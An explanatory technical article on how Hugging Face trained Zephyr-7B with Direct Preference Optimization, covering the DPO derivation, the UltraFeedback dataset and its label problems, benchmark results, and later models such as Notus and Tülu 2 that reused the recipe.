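# Zephyr-7B and the spread of Direct Preference Optimization in open-weight chat models

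## How Zephyr-7B was trained

Zephyr-7B is an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters, which anyone can download and train further. Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of machine-learning models and datasets, released it in October 2023. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a language model to favour the better of two answers. A Stanford group had published DPO in May 2023, but few open projects had got it to work since. Zephyr was the first model trained with DPO to draw wide notice.

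Every chat model begins as a base model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. When given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer by training it to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference tuning usually comes after SFT and uses preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse).

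The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to develop ChatGPT. People compare answers, and engineers use those comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers. The chat model then writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the chat model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the chat model similar to its original version, because otherwise it can start producing strange text that the reward model overrates. This is called online training because the model generates new answers as it trains, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand.

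Most open chat models in mid-2023 were fine-tuned using only SFT. Nathan Lambert, a reinforcement learning researcher who worked at Hugging Face that year and co-authored the Zephyr paper, recounts this history in a Stanford talk, *Aligning Open Language Models*. The models followed the example of Alpaca, whose developers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on them. Soon a new model of this kind seemed to appear every week. Only a few groups got PPO to work, including CarperAI with StableVicuna in April 2023.

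Tunstall gave the reasons on the podcast Learning from Machine Learning on 3 October 2023, shortly before Zephyr came out. Preference data was expensive to acquire, the training needed far more computing power than SFT, and PPO was unstable unless its settings were right. In their slides, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching also complain about having to manage three language models at once: the chat model, its frozen starting copy and the reward model.

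### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. What remains is one loss function on preference pairs, which an engineer can minimise much as in SFT. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives it from the goal that RLHF already had:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

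Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward. The chat model $\pi$ is a probability distribution over answers, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's answers, so one can fold the reward into the same logarithm. Up to a term that does not depend on $\pi$, the whole objective then becomes the divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted version of the reference model. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best $\pi$ is that reweighted model:

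$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

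(The Zephyr paper mistakenly omits the logarithm of the ratio from this formula, but includes it in its loss.) Any chat model therefore has an implicit reward, which is higher for an answer the more likely the model is to give it relative to the reference model.

The last step needs a model of how preferences arise. The usual one, Bradley–Terry, makes the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of two rewards enters, and both belong to the same prompt, so the troublesome $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Training then means making the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

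$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c)-\rho(y_r)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$, the log-ratio of an answer $y$, is the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model.

At the start of training, the chat model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on a pair of answers is $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats (natural-log units), making it about 7.4 times as likely, and lowers that of the rejected answer by 8. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used for Zephyr, the margin inside the sigmoid is now $0.1\times(2+8)=1.0$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0)\approx 0.313$.

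The size of each update also depends on the margin. The gradient has a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.27 at the end, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight. The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer had lost 2 nats and the rejected one had lost 12, the loss would still be 0.313.

### From the DPO paper to Zephyr

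Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues released the DPO paper on 29 May 2023. According to Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, the models that made DPO well known came more than four months later. Lambert recalls that everyone read the paper but did not know what to do with it, and that "we were kind of losing hope on DPO at many times".

Zephyr relied on two things that did not exist in May. The first was its base model, Mistral 7B, which the Paris company Mistral released in September and which was better than earlier models of its size. The second was UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four model answers and GPT-4's ratings of them. Ratings from a language model instead of people are called AI feedback, and using them avoided the cost that Tunstall had complained of.

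The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and anyone could have tried a lower one as early as June. Zephyr's DPO stage used a peak of 5e-7. In *RLHF progress*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert compares this with a common default of 3e-4, which is 600 times higher. He considers the low rate clearly necessary for scaling DPO, but suspects that something about UltraFeedback also helped. An Nvidia comparison in which DPO lost to PPO used 9e-6, which Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* calls high compared with the more successful DPO runs.

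New automatic tests probably also played some part. The Zephyr team relied on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two cheap tests that both date from June 2023. Before then, according to Lambert, a small team had little way to tell within minutes whether a new training run had helped.

It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. Lambert was close to the work, but his explanation is retrospective, and the Zephyr paper reports no runs with an older base model, other preference data, or a higher DPO learning rate.

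Tunstall and Beeching were well placed to find the combination. They were the two members of H4, a Hugging Face team formed in January 2023 whose name stands for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy". Tunstall told TechCrunch, in *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models* (2023), that the release of ChatGPT made them wonder what it would take to replicate it with open software and models. They had help from colleagues and a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia A100 processors. On *Learning from Machine Learning*, Tunstall described thousands of experiments to find settings that made reinforcement learning work on Llama and Falcon models, and mentioned in passing that the team was also "exploring" DPO.

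Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, tells a quicker story in a LinkedIn post that Park (2023) reproduces in *Model*. Tunstall and Beeching were talking about Mistral 7B over coffee when one of them suggested fine-tuning it with DPO. The next day they searched the datasets on Hugging Face's site and found UltraFeedback and a companion dataset, UltraChat, both from a group at Tsinghua University. After a few rounds of training, they had the strongest model they had seen on their benchmarks, and their colleague Alexander Rush proposed writing a paper.

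Wolf describes DPO as "just" posted, but it was about four months old at the time, and the podcast interview makes a sudden inspiration unlikely. The two accounts are consistent if the new idea over coffee was to combine DPO with Mistral 7B. In the Zephyr paper, the team thanks Mitchell, Rafailov and Sharma, three of DPO's inventors, for sharing their insights on the method.

### The recipe

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which other language models supply all the training data, without human labeling. The paper calls this distillation because a small model learns from the output of larger ones.

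The SFT stage used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated over 30 topics and 20 types of text. The team first trained on the full set, but the resulting model capitalised words wrongly and would open replies with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Both habits came from the data. The team corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the dataset, and filtered out the unwanted kinds of reply, aiming only for helpfulness and not considering safety. About 200,000 dialogues remained. The team trained the model on these for one epoch, with a peak learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 512.

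For the DPO stage, the team built preference pairs from UltraFeedback, taking the answer with the highest mean score from GPT-4 as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. In each update, the frozen SFT model and the model being trained both compute the probability of each answer. The loss compares these probabilities, and its gradient updates only the model being trained. Neither model generates text during this stage, which is a large part of why DPO needs much less compute than PPO.

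DPO used a peak learning rate of 5e-7, $\beta=0.1$, 32 pairs per update and three epochs (passes through the data). Each epoch of UltraFeedback takes roughly 2,000 updates. The learning rate was 40 times lower than for SFT; Tunstall and Beeching later recommended a factor of about 100 as a rule of thumb.

The team updated all of the model's parameters and did not try LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights. That choice may have mattered, because Lambert remembers much excitement at Hugging Face in mid-2023 about doing RLHF with LoRA on a single consumer graphics card, and then weeks when nobody produced a really good model that way. Each of Zephyr's runs took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours, which is beyond a hobbyist's desktop but within reach of many university groups and small companies.

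### Benchmark results

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval both use GPT-4 to judge a model's answers. MT-Bench has 80 opening questions, each with a fixed follow-up, across eight areas that include writing, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each one with an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

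Tunstall and colleagues report these scores, among others:

| Model | Parameters | Training method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7B | SFT, then DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | SFT | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7B | PPO with AI feedback | 6.19 | 87.83 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | SFT | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.37 |
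| GPT-4 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.28 |

Zephyr drew attention for its comparison with Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times the size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.34 to 6.86. On AlpacaEval it scored two points lower, but each score had a standard error of about one point, so the result is best read as a near tie that leans towards Llama.

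DPO explains only part of Zephyr's MT-Bench win over Llama-2-Chat-70B. Mistral-Instruct, which shares Zephyr's base model and had no preference tuning, scored 6.84, nearly matching Llama-2-Chat-70B. The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output. Zephyr scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on AlpacaEval but well below it on MT-Bench. Tunstall and colleagues warn that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent real use.

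Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in maths and coding. This weakness is visible even in one of the paper's showcase examples, which the paper acknowledges was cherry-picked. A start-up spends \$8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in each year after. The SFT model gets the two-year total wrong, while the DPO model correctly gives \$12,000. In its answer to the follow-up question, however, the DPO model adds 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 and gets 12,000 instead of 14,000.

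The team also ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of multiple-choice tests, to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's knowledge and reasoning. Zephyr scored highest of the 7B chat models on all four tests. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, it scored 61.44, compared with 55.38 for Mistral-Instruct and 69.83 for Llama-2-Chat-70B. The results don't include Mistral 7B itself, so they can't show whether fine-tuning caused any damage.

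### What the preference tuning added

To separate the stages, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways. The AlpacaEval figures carry their standard errors.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| One epoch of SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| The same SFT, then one epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
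| The same SFT, then one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

DPO without SFT failed badly. The model had never learned the format of a conversation. In the paper's sample, it gives a sensible answer and then keeps printing the markers that open each speaker's turn, with no text between them.

The last two rows are the most informative because both runs started from the same SFT model and used the same preference dataset. Training the model to imitate the best answers lowered its scores by 0.45 on MT-Bench and seven points on AlpacaEval, though the paper's text describes this step only as having no impact. Training on the contrast between better and worse answers raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. This is decent evidence that the rejected answers carry useful information, but the comparison is imperfect because the paper's SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of its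 DPO runs.

"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" describes the gain from DPO as large on both benchmarks, but that is wrong for AlpacaEval. The win rate rose from 85.65 to 86.07, and with a standard error of 1.22, this 0.42-point rise can't be distinguished from no change. The final model reached 90.60 only after three epochs of DPO.

The extra epochs of DPO did not lower chat scores. After one epoch the model ranked the pairs in its training data almost perfectly but was much less accurate on held-out pairs, which usually means a model has memorised its data and will do worse on anything new. Yet the best model the team found had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, a result they call surprising and do not explain. One possible reason is that ranking a fixed set of pairs and writing good answers are different skills, so near-perfect ranking need not make the answers worse. The team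 chose the number of epochs with MT-Bench scores in view, however, so the 7.34 on that benchmark is probably slightly inflated.

However, longer DPO training lowered the scores when the SFT stage ran for more than one epoch. Tunstall and Beeching therefore advised others that the best SFT model does not make the best DPO model.

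## The UltraFeedback binarized dataset and its reuse

Zephyr's preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which the Tsinghua group published in October 2023. Most existing open preference datasets were small or limited to one task, such as summarisation. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) designed UltraFeedback to be both large and varied.

### Prompts, answers and ratings

The group gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Another 10,000 came from UltraChat, which also supplied Zephyr's SFT data, and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, whose prompts a language model had made progressively harder. FLAN added a wide range of conventional language tasks. For truthfulness, the group included the training questions of FalseQA, which rest on false premises, and all 818 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit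 popular misconceptions.

For each prompt, the group drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. Several model families appear at more than one size, so answers in a similar style vary in quality. Llama-2-Chat, for example, is in the pool at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If all the answers in a certain style came from strong models, a model trained on the data could learn the style rather than the quality.

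GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. It scored all four answers together, using a written guide to what each score means, and had to justify its scores. In a separate pass, GPT-4 assessed the answers one at a time, writing a critique and giving an overall score for each.

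Every answer therefore has two scores, the mean of its four ratings and the overall score. Cui and colleagues recommend the ratings. They trained one reward model on each and tested both on four datasets of human preferences. The models did about equally well on three, but on WebGPT the one trained on the ratings predicted 65.2% of people's choices, compared with 62.0% for the other. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 scores less consistently when given one answer at a time.

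### From four answers to one pair

The Zephyr team kept one of the six possible pairs from each set of four answers, matching the top-rated answer with one chosen at random from the other three. If the four answers have mean ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0, the rating gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 0.5, 1.0 or 2.5 with equal probability, for an average of 1.33. Always rejecting the lowest-rated answer would give a gap of 2.5.

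Tunstall and colleagues preferred the random rule because it makes the data more diverse and DPO's task harder. A pair with an obviously bad answer soon has little effect on DPO's updates. But GPT-4 is more likely to misrank a close pair. A gap of 0.5 is two rating points in total across four criteria. The team did not report a run with the lowest-rated answers, so it is unclear whether the random rule helped.

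Discarding the other five pairs probably did little harm. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes DPO runs on three versions of UltraFeedback with the same prompts but different numbers of pairs (64,000, 180,000 and 383,000). The largest version used essentially every pair, but the model trained on it did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on some tests.

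### Test questions in the training data

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train Tülu 2 and noticed that the dataset contained TruthfulQA questions. They left TruthfulQA out of every comparison involving a model trained on UltraFeedback, including their own. TruthfulQA was also one of the four Open LLM Leaderboard tests on which Zephyr led the 7B chat models. Its lead over Mistral-Instruct was small, 57.44 to 56.28, and training on the questions could easily account for it.

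The overlap probably inflated such models' scores, but it is hard to say by how much, because preference tuning can raise TruthfulQA scores without overlap. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained the same Llama 3.1 8B chat model on several preference datasets. UltraFeedback raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 46.84 to 50.26, while Tülu 3's preference data raised it to 56.78. A contamination check in *SmolTulu* (2024) found only 0.61% of TruthfulQA, about five questions, in the Tülu 3 data.

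### Argilla's correction

While browsing the pairs, Argilla, a data annotation company, also found that some chosen answers had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* puts the number of faulty examples at about 2,000.

This very likely affected Zephyr. Its paper describes pairs built from the mean ratings, but Argilla states in its announcement of Notus that Zephyr's data used the overall scores. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean ratings, the chosen answer changed in about half of them. If the released pairs had already been based on those ratings, only ties could have changed.

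The 2,000 faulty scores are too few to account for changes to half of the 64,000 pairs. Most of the changes must come from prompts where GPT-4's two assessments rank different answers first, or where several answers tie for first place.

Argilla's fix was to use the mean ratings throughout. It then repeated Zephyr's DPO stage on the new pairs, starting from the same SFT model, and released the result as Notus-7B on 1 December 2023. Argilla reports these scores, among others:

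| Test | Zephyr-7B | Notus-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win %) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| ARC (school science) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |

The last four rows come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose figures for Zephyr differ slightly from those in the Zephyr paper. Notus gained about two points on knowledge, science and maths. Its TruthfulQA score fell, even though Argilla had unknowingly trained it on those questions too. The chat scores hardly changed, and the AlpacaEval difference of 0.82 points is smaller than the standard error of Zephyr's score. Replacing half of the chosen answers therefore made little difference to how well the model chatted, perhaps because many of the old answers were nearly as good as the new ones.

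### Later audits of the labels

More recent audits compared the labels with the scores of independent reward models. Djuhera and colleagues ran one reward model over five preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, it scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 audit, rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with two other general-purpose reward models, whose scores matched the labels in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs.

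Reward models make mistakes too, and many pairs are close in quality, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Raters of chat answers often disagree. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

The 2026 audit also used a scorer trained to judge safety, which agreed with the labels in 45.2% of pairs, slightly less than chance. The four criteria GPT-4 used did not include harmlessness, so there was no reason to expect close agreement. A result this close to 50% is weak evidence that the labels favour unsafe answers, but it suggests that a model trained on them will learn little about safety.

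### How others reused the data

Cleaned copies appeared after Ivison and colleagues' discovery. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, the Hugging Face user YodelJudo names one from the Allen Institute and another from Argilla, and asks the developers of a model trained on the original dataset whether they plan to train a new version on clean data.

Other developers kept the prompts and replaced the answers. The Tülu 3 team took 41,635 prompts from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, generated answers with newer models, and had GPT-4o rate those answers on the same four criteria. The resulting pairs make up about 15% of the 271,409 used for the 8B model. To build its pairs, the team averaged the ratings, as Argilla had, and picked the lower-rated answer at random, so both methods were still in use a year after Zephyr. Argilla added the rating procedure to distilabel, its tool for generating training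 data.

The ratings are also useful for purposes other than training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*, an entry in a database of model evaluations, arranges them in a table of 17 models by 63,932 prompts. Only 24% of the cells have a rating because each prompt has answers from four models.

UltraFeedback also became a common dataset for comparing training methods. The Tülu 3 team used it to choose a loss function, starting from an early SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. DPO with Zephyr's settings lowered the average to 55.2. The best PPO run scored 55.5, and the best run with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, scored 52.9. Length-normalised DPO scored 57.3. It divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, so that an answer does not get a larger margin just for being longer.

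That comparison is less decisive than it looks because the team tried six settings for length-normalised DPO and only one for ordinary DPO. The six results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, and the settings affected the results more than the method did.

### What makes a preference pair useful

In the Tülu 3 experiments, adding new prompts improved the results, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than ones it had. Including answers from the model being trained also helped, but UltraFeedback cannot contain answers from models newer than those used to build it.

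When the team kept UltraFeedback's prompts but regenerated the answers and ratings, models trained on the new version performed better than those trained on the original. The team's final mix beat UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. They suspect that the 70B model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than itself.

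Geng and colleagues found that weak answers can still be useful when paired with even weaker rejected answers. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, and trained newer Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. This matches the contrast between SFT and DPO in the Zephyr team's tests.

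Their explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is as good as what it already writes. They tested this by counting bold section headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 times per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, and reversing the preference cut it to 1.1. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference, far beyond any example in the data.

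Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct parameters, scaled to length one, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the parameters of a better and a worse teacher. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels pushes it along the difference between the two, after scaling each to length one. That difference satisfies

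$$\Big\langle \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},\ \theta^*\Big\rangle=\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)>0,$$

so part of the push is towards the correct answer, however bad both teachers are. The rest reflects the teachers' errors. With many parameters, those errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own and rarely make them worse, as long as training stops before the student absorbs too many of them.

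To try this at full scale, they took Tülu 3's prompts and paired answers from a 3B Qwen model with answers from the 1.5B version, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. An 8B model trained on these pairs averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the one trained on Tülu 3's own pairs. The GPT-4o ratings for Tülu 3's pairs had cost about \$10,000.

GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of these labels. Relabelling the same answers with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average score of 62.9, no better than trusting the larger model. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs do harm training. They filtered and combined five datasets into a mix of 190,000 pairs, which beat Tülu 3's larger set on all eight models tested. But they also selected for prompt quality and type of task, and found that no single filter was enough. The relabelling test better isolates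 the effect of the labels, and like Notus it suggests that a moderate number of doubtful labels does little damage.

The size of the quality gap between the two answers mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o score a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. But training the 8B model to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in those runs, and the researchers suspect it taught the model to avoid good behaviour.

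In the example above, the random rule gives an average gap of 1.33 and the lowest-answer rule gives 2.5, both well above 0.55. The comparison is rough because the raters and models differ, but it suggests the Zephyr team would have done about equally well with either rule.

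## How other models took up the recipe

Zephyr was easy to copy because Hugging Face published nearly everything needed to reproduce it. Even so, later models' documented links to Zephyr range from an exact copy of its DPO settings to no stated connection.

### TRL and the Alignment Handbook

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's open-source fine-tuning library, which had a ready-made DPO trainer. A user gives the trainer an SFT model and preference pairs, and it runs the DPO updates. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the loss adds four to six lines of code to an ordinary training setup.

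Hugging Face published Zephyr's training settings in the Alignment Handbook, a public code repository with scripts and instructions for both training stages. The company also released the filtered UltraChat data, UltraFeedback binarized and SFT checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from before DPO. With a checkpoint, a researcher can skip the first stage and test a new preference dataset or loss from the same starting point as others. Argilla trained Notus-7B this way.

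Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* adds a log of the whole DPO run, which is useful because a successful run can look like a failing one. The loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest logged value, 0.496, after 400 updates, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. It finished at about 0.75, worse than the 0.693 before DPO. The final model still ranked 78% of the held-out pairs correctly, so the high loss must come from pairs that it ranked wrongly by wide margins. Engineers often stop training when the held-out loss starts to rise, which here would have cut off most of the run that produced Zephyr's chat scores. The implicit reward of the chosen answers also fell during training, which Interconnects described as normal.

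The handbook also has a version of the recipe that needs less memory. It uses QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* started from an SFT checkpoint also trained with QLoRA, and its DPO stage used a learning rate of 5e-6, ten times Zephyr's. QLoRA may reduce quality. When Ivison and colleagues used it for the SFT stage of a 7B Llama 2 model, the model scored 56.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.9 for full fine-tuning. At 70B the gap was smaller, with 78.6 for QLoRA and 86.6 for full fine-tuning.

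TRL has since become common infrastructure. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month and lists DPO among the few methods whose interface the company promises to keep stable. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, run on top of TRL. Of the nine training libraries the announcement compares, five support preference tuning. All five offer DPO, and two of them offer no other preference method. People also use TRL for SFT and reinforcement learning, so its downloads don't measure how many people use DPO.

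### Tülu 2

The best-documented copy of Zephyr's recipe is Tülu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2023. Lambert had moved there from Hugging Face. In the Latent Space podcast interview *RLHF 201*, he recalls that Hamish Ivison, a graduate student, already had working DPO code, and that the institute could use Google's TPUs, chips built for machine learning. Nobody had publicly trained a 70B model with DPO, so the team tried it with Zephyr's exact settings and no preliminary experiments.

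The first 70B run converged and produced a strong model. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he had never before had a first run succeed in his machine-learning career.

What the team copied was the DPO stage. Most of the rest was different:

| | Zephyr-7B | Tülu 2+DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B |
| SFT data | About 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, all synthetic | 326,154 examples, human and synthetic |
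| SFT epochs | 1 | 2 |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback, binarized | UltraFeedback, filtered and binarized |
| DPO learning rate | 5e-7 | 5e-7 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 32 |
| DPO epochs | 3 | 3 |
| Code | TRL | EasyLM, written in JAX |

ShareGPT was the largest part of Tülu 2's SFT data, with 114,046 examples. The team combined it with conventional language tasks, worked reasoning examples, code, scientific text and conversations written by volunteers. Tülu 2 used a separate codebase, which makes the result more convincing because it shows that Zephyr's success did not depend on a quirk of TRL.

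Ivison and colleagues were surprised that the settings worked at every size. Larger models often need a lower learning rate, and the team halved the SFT rate for the 70B model but kept the DPO rate at 5e-7. The 70B DPO run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system, while Zephyr's runs took a few hours on 16 GPUs.

The scores before and after DPO were:

| Tülu 2 model | MT-Bench, SFT only | MT-Bench, with DPO | AlpacaEval, SFT only | AlpacaEval, with DPO |
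|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.30 | 6.27 | 73.9 | 85.1 |
| 13B | 6.70 | 7.00 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| 70B | 7.49 | 7.89 | 86.6 | 95.1 |

At release, the 70B model had the highest MT-Bench score of any open-weight model. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that its AlpacaEval score rose about 5 points in the first epoch, another 4 in the second and very little in the third. (These figures are rounded; the total gain in the table is 8.5.) The team took the choice of three epochs from Zephyr rather than testing it, and kept the third for what Lambert called "mostly vibes reasons".

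Comparing Zephyr with Tülu 2 7B helps show how much of Zephyr's quality came from its DPO settings. Tülu 2 used the same settings and preference data from the same source, but when Ivison and colleagues tested both models, Zephyr scored 7.35 on MT-Bench and Tülu 2 scored 6.27. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the base models and SFT data. Zephyr was built on Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 on Llama 2, and Lambert thought Mistral was almost certainly better at this size. On AlpacaEval the two chat models were nearly level, at 86.3 and 85.1, although Zephyr's answers were almost twice as long on average.

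Adopting the DPO stage also did not reproduce Zephyr's behaviour on harmful prompts. On ToxiGen, which uses prompts designed to elicit toxic text, Zephyr produced such text 64% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Tülu 2 7B after DPO. Tülu 2 was already at 7% before DPO, so most of the difference existed before preference tuning. Interconnects links Zephyr's high figure to its SFT data, from which the Hugging Face team had filtered out refusals and similar replies.

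DPO had little effect on most of the other tests, but it lowered the 70B model's score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, from 53.6 to 35.8. That drop was enough to pull the model's average over seven tests down from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues point out that both the SFT and the preference data were mostly in English, and they suggest adding other languages to each stage.

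The institute continued to use DPO. It trained its *Tulu 3* models, which have up to 405 billion parameters, with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning.

### Models built with Zephyr's data and code

Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, named its three-billion-parameter model Stable LM Zephyr 3B after Zephyr. In *Introducing Stable LM Zephyr 3B*, the company writes that it adapted Zephyr's training pipeline. The SFT stage combined UltraChat with three other instruction datasets, and the DPO stage used UltraFeedback. The model card, *StableLM Zephyr 3B*, describes the model more loosely as "inspired by" the Zephyr pipeline.

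In an early draft of the card, Stability AI names the Alignment Handbook as the library and lists Hugging Face's own versions of both datasets, including UltraFeedback binarized. The draft also lists a second preference dataset, Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, which is not in the announcement. For SFT, it lists SlimOrca where the announcement lists Capybara. The final data may therefore have differed from the draft, but the draft links the model to Zephyr's code and data, which is much more specific than a shared name.

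Stability AI changed the recipe by adding MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems, to the SFT data. Its 3B model scored 42.15 on GSM8K, compared with 12.74 for Zephyr-7B. Notus's corrected preference pairs had added less than three points, so the SFT data is a more likely cause of the improvement than DPO.

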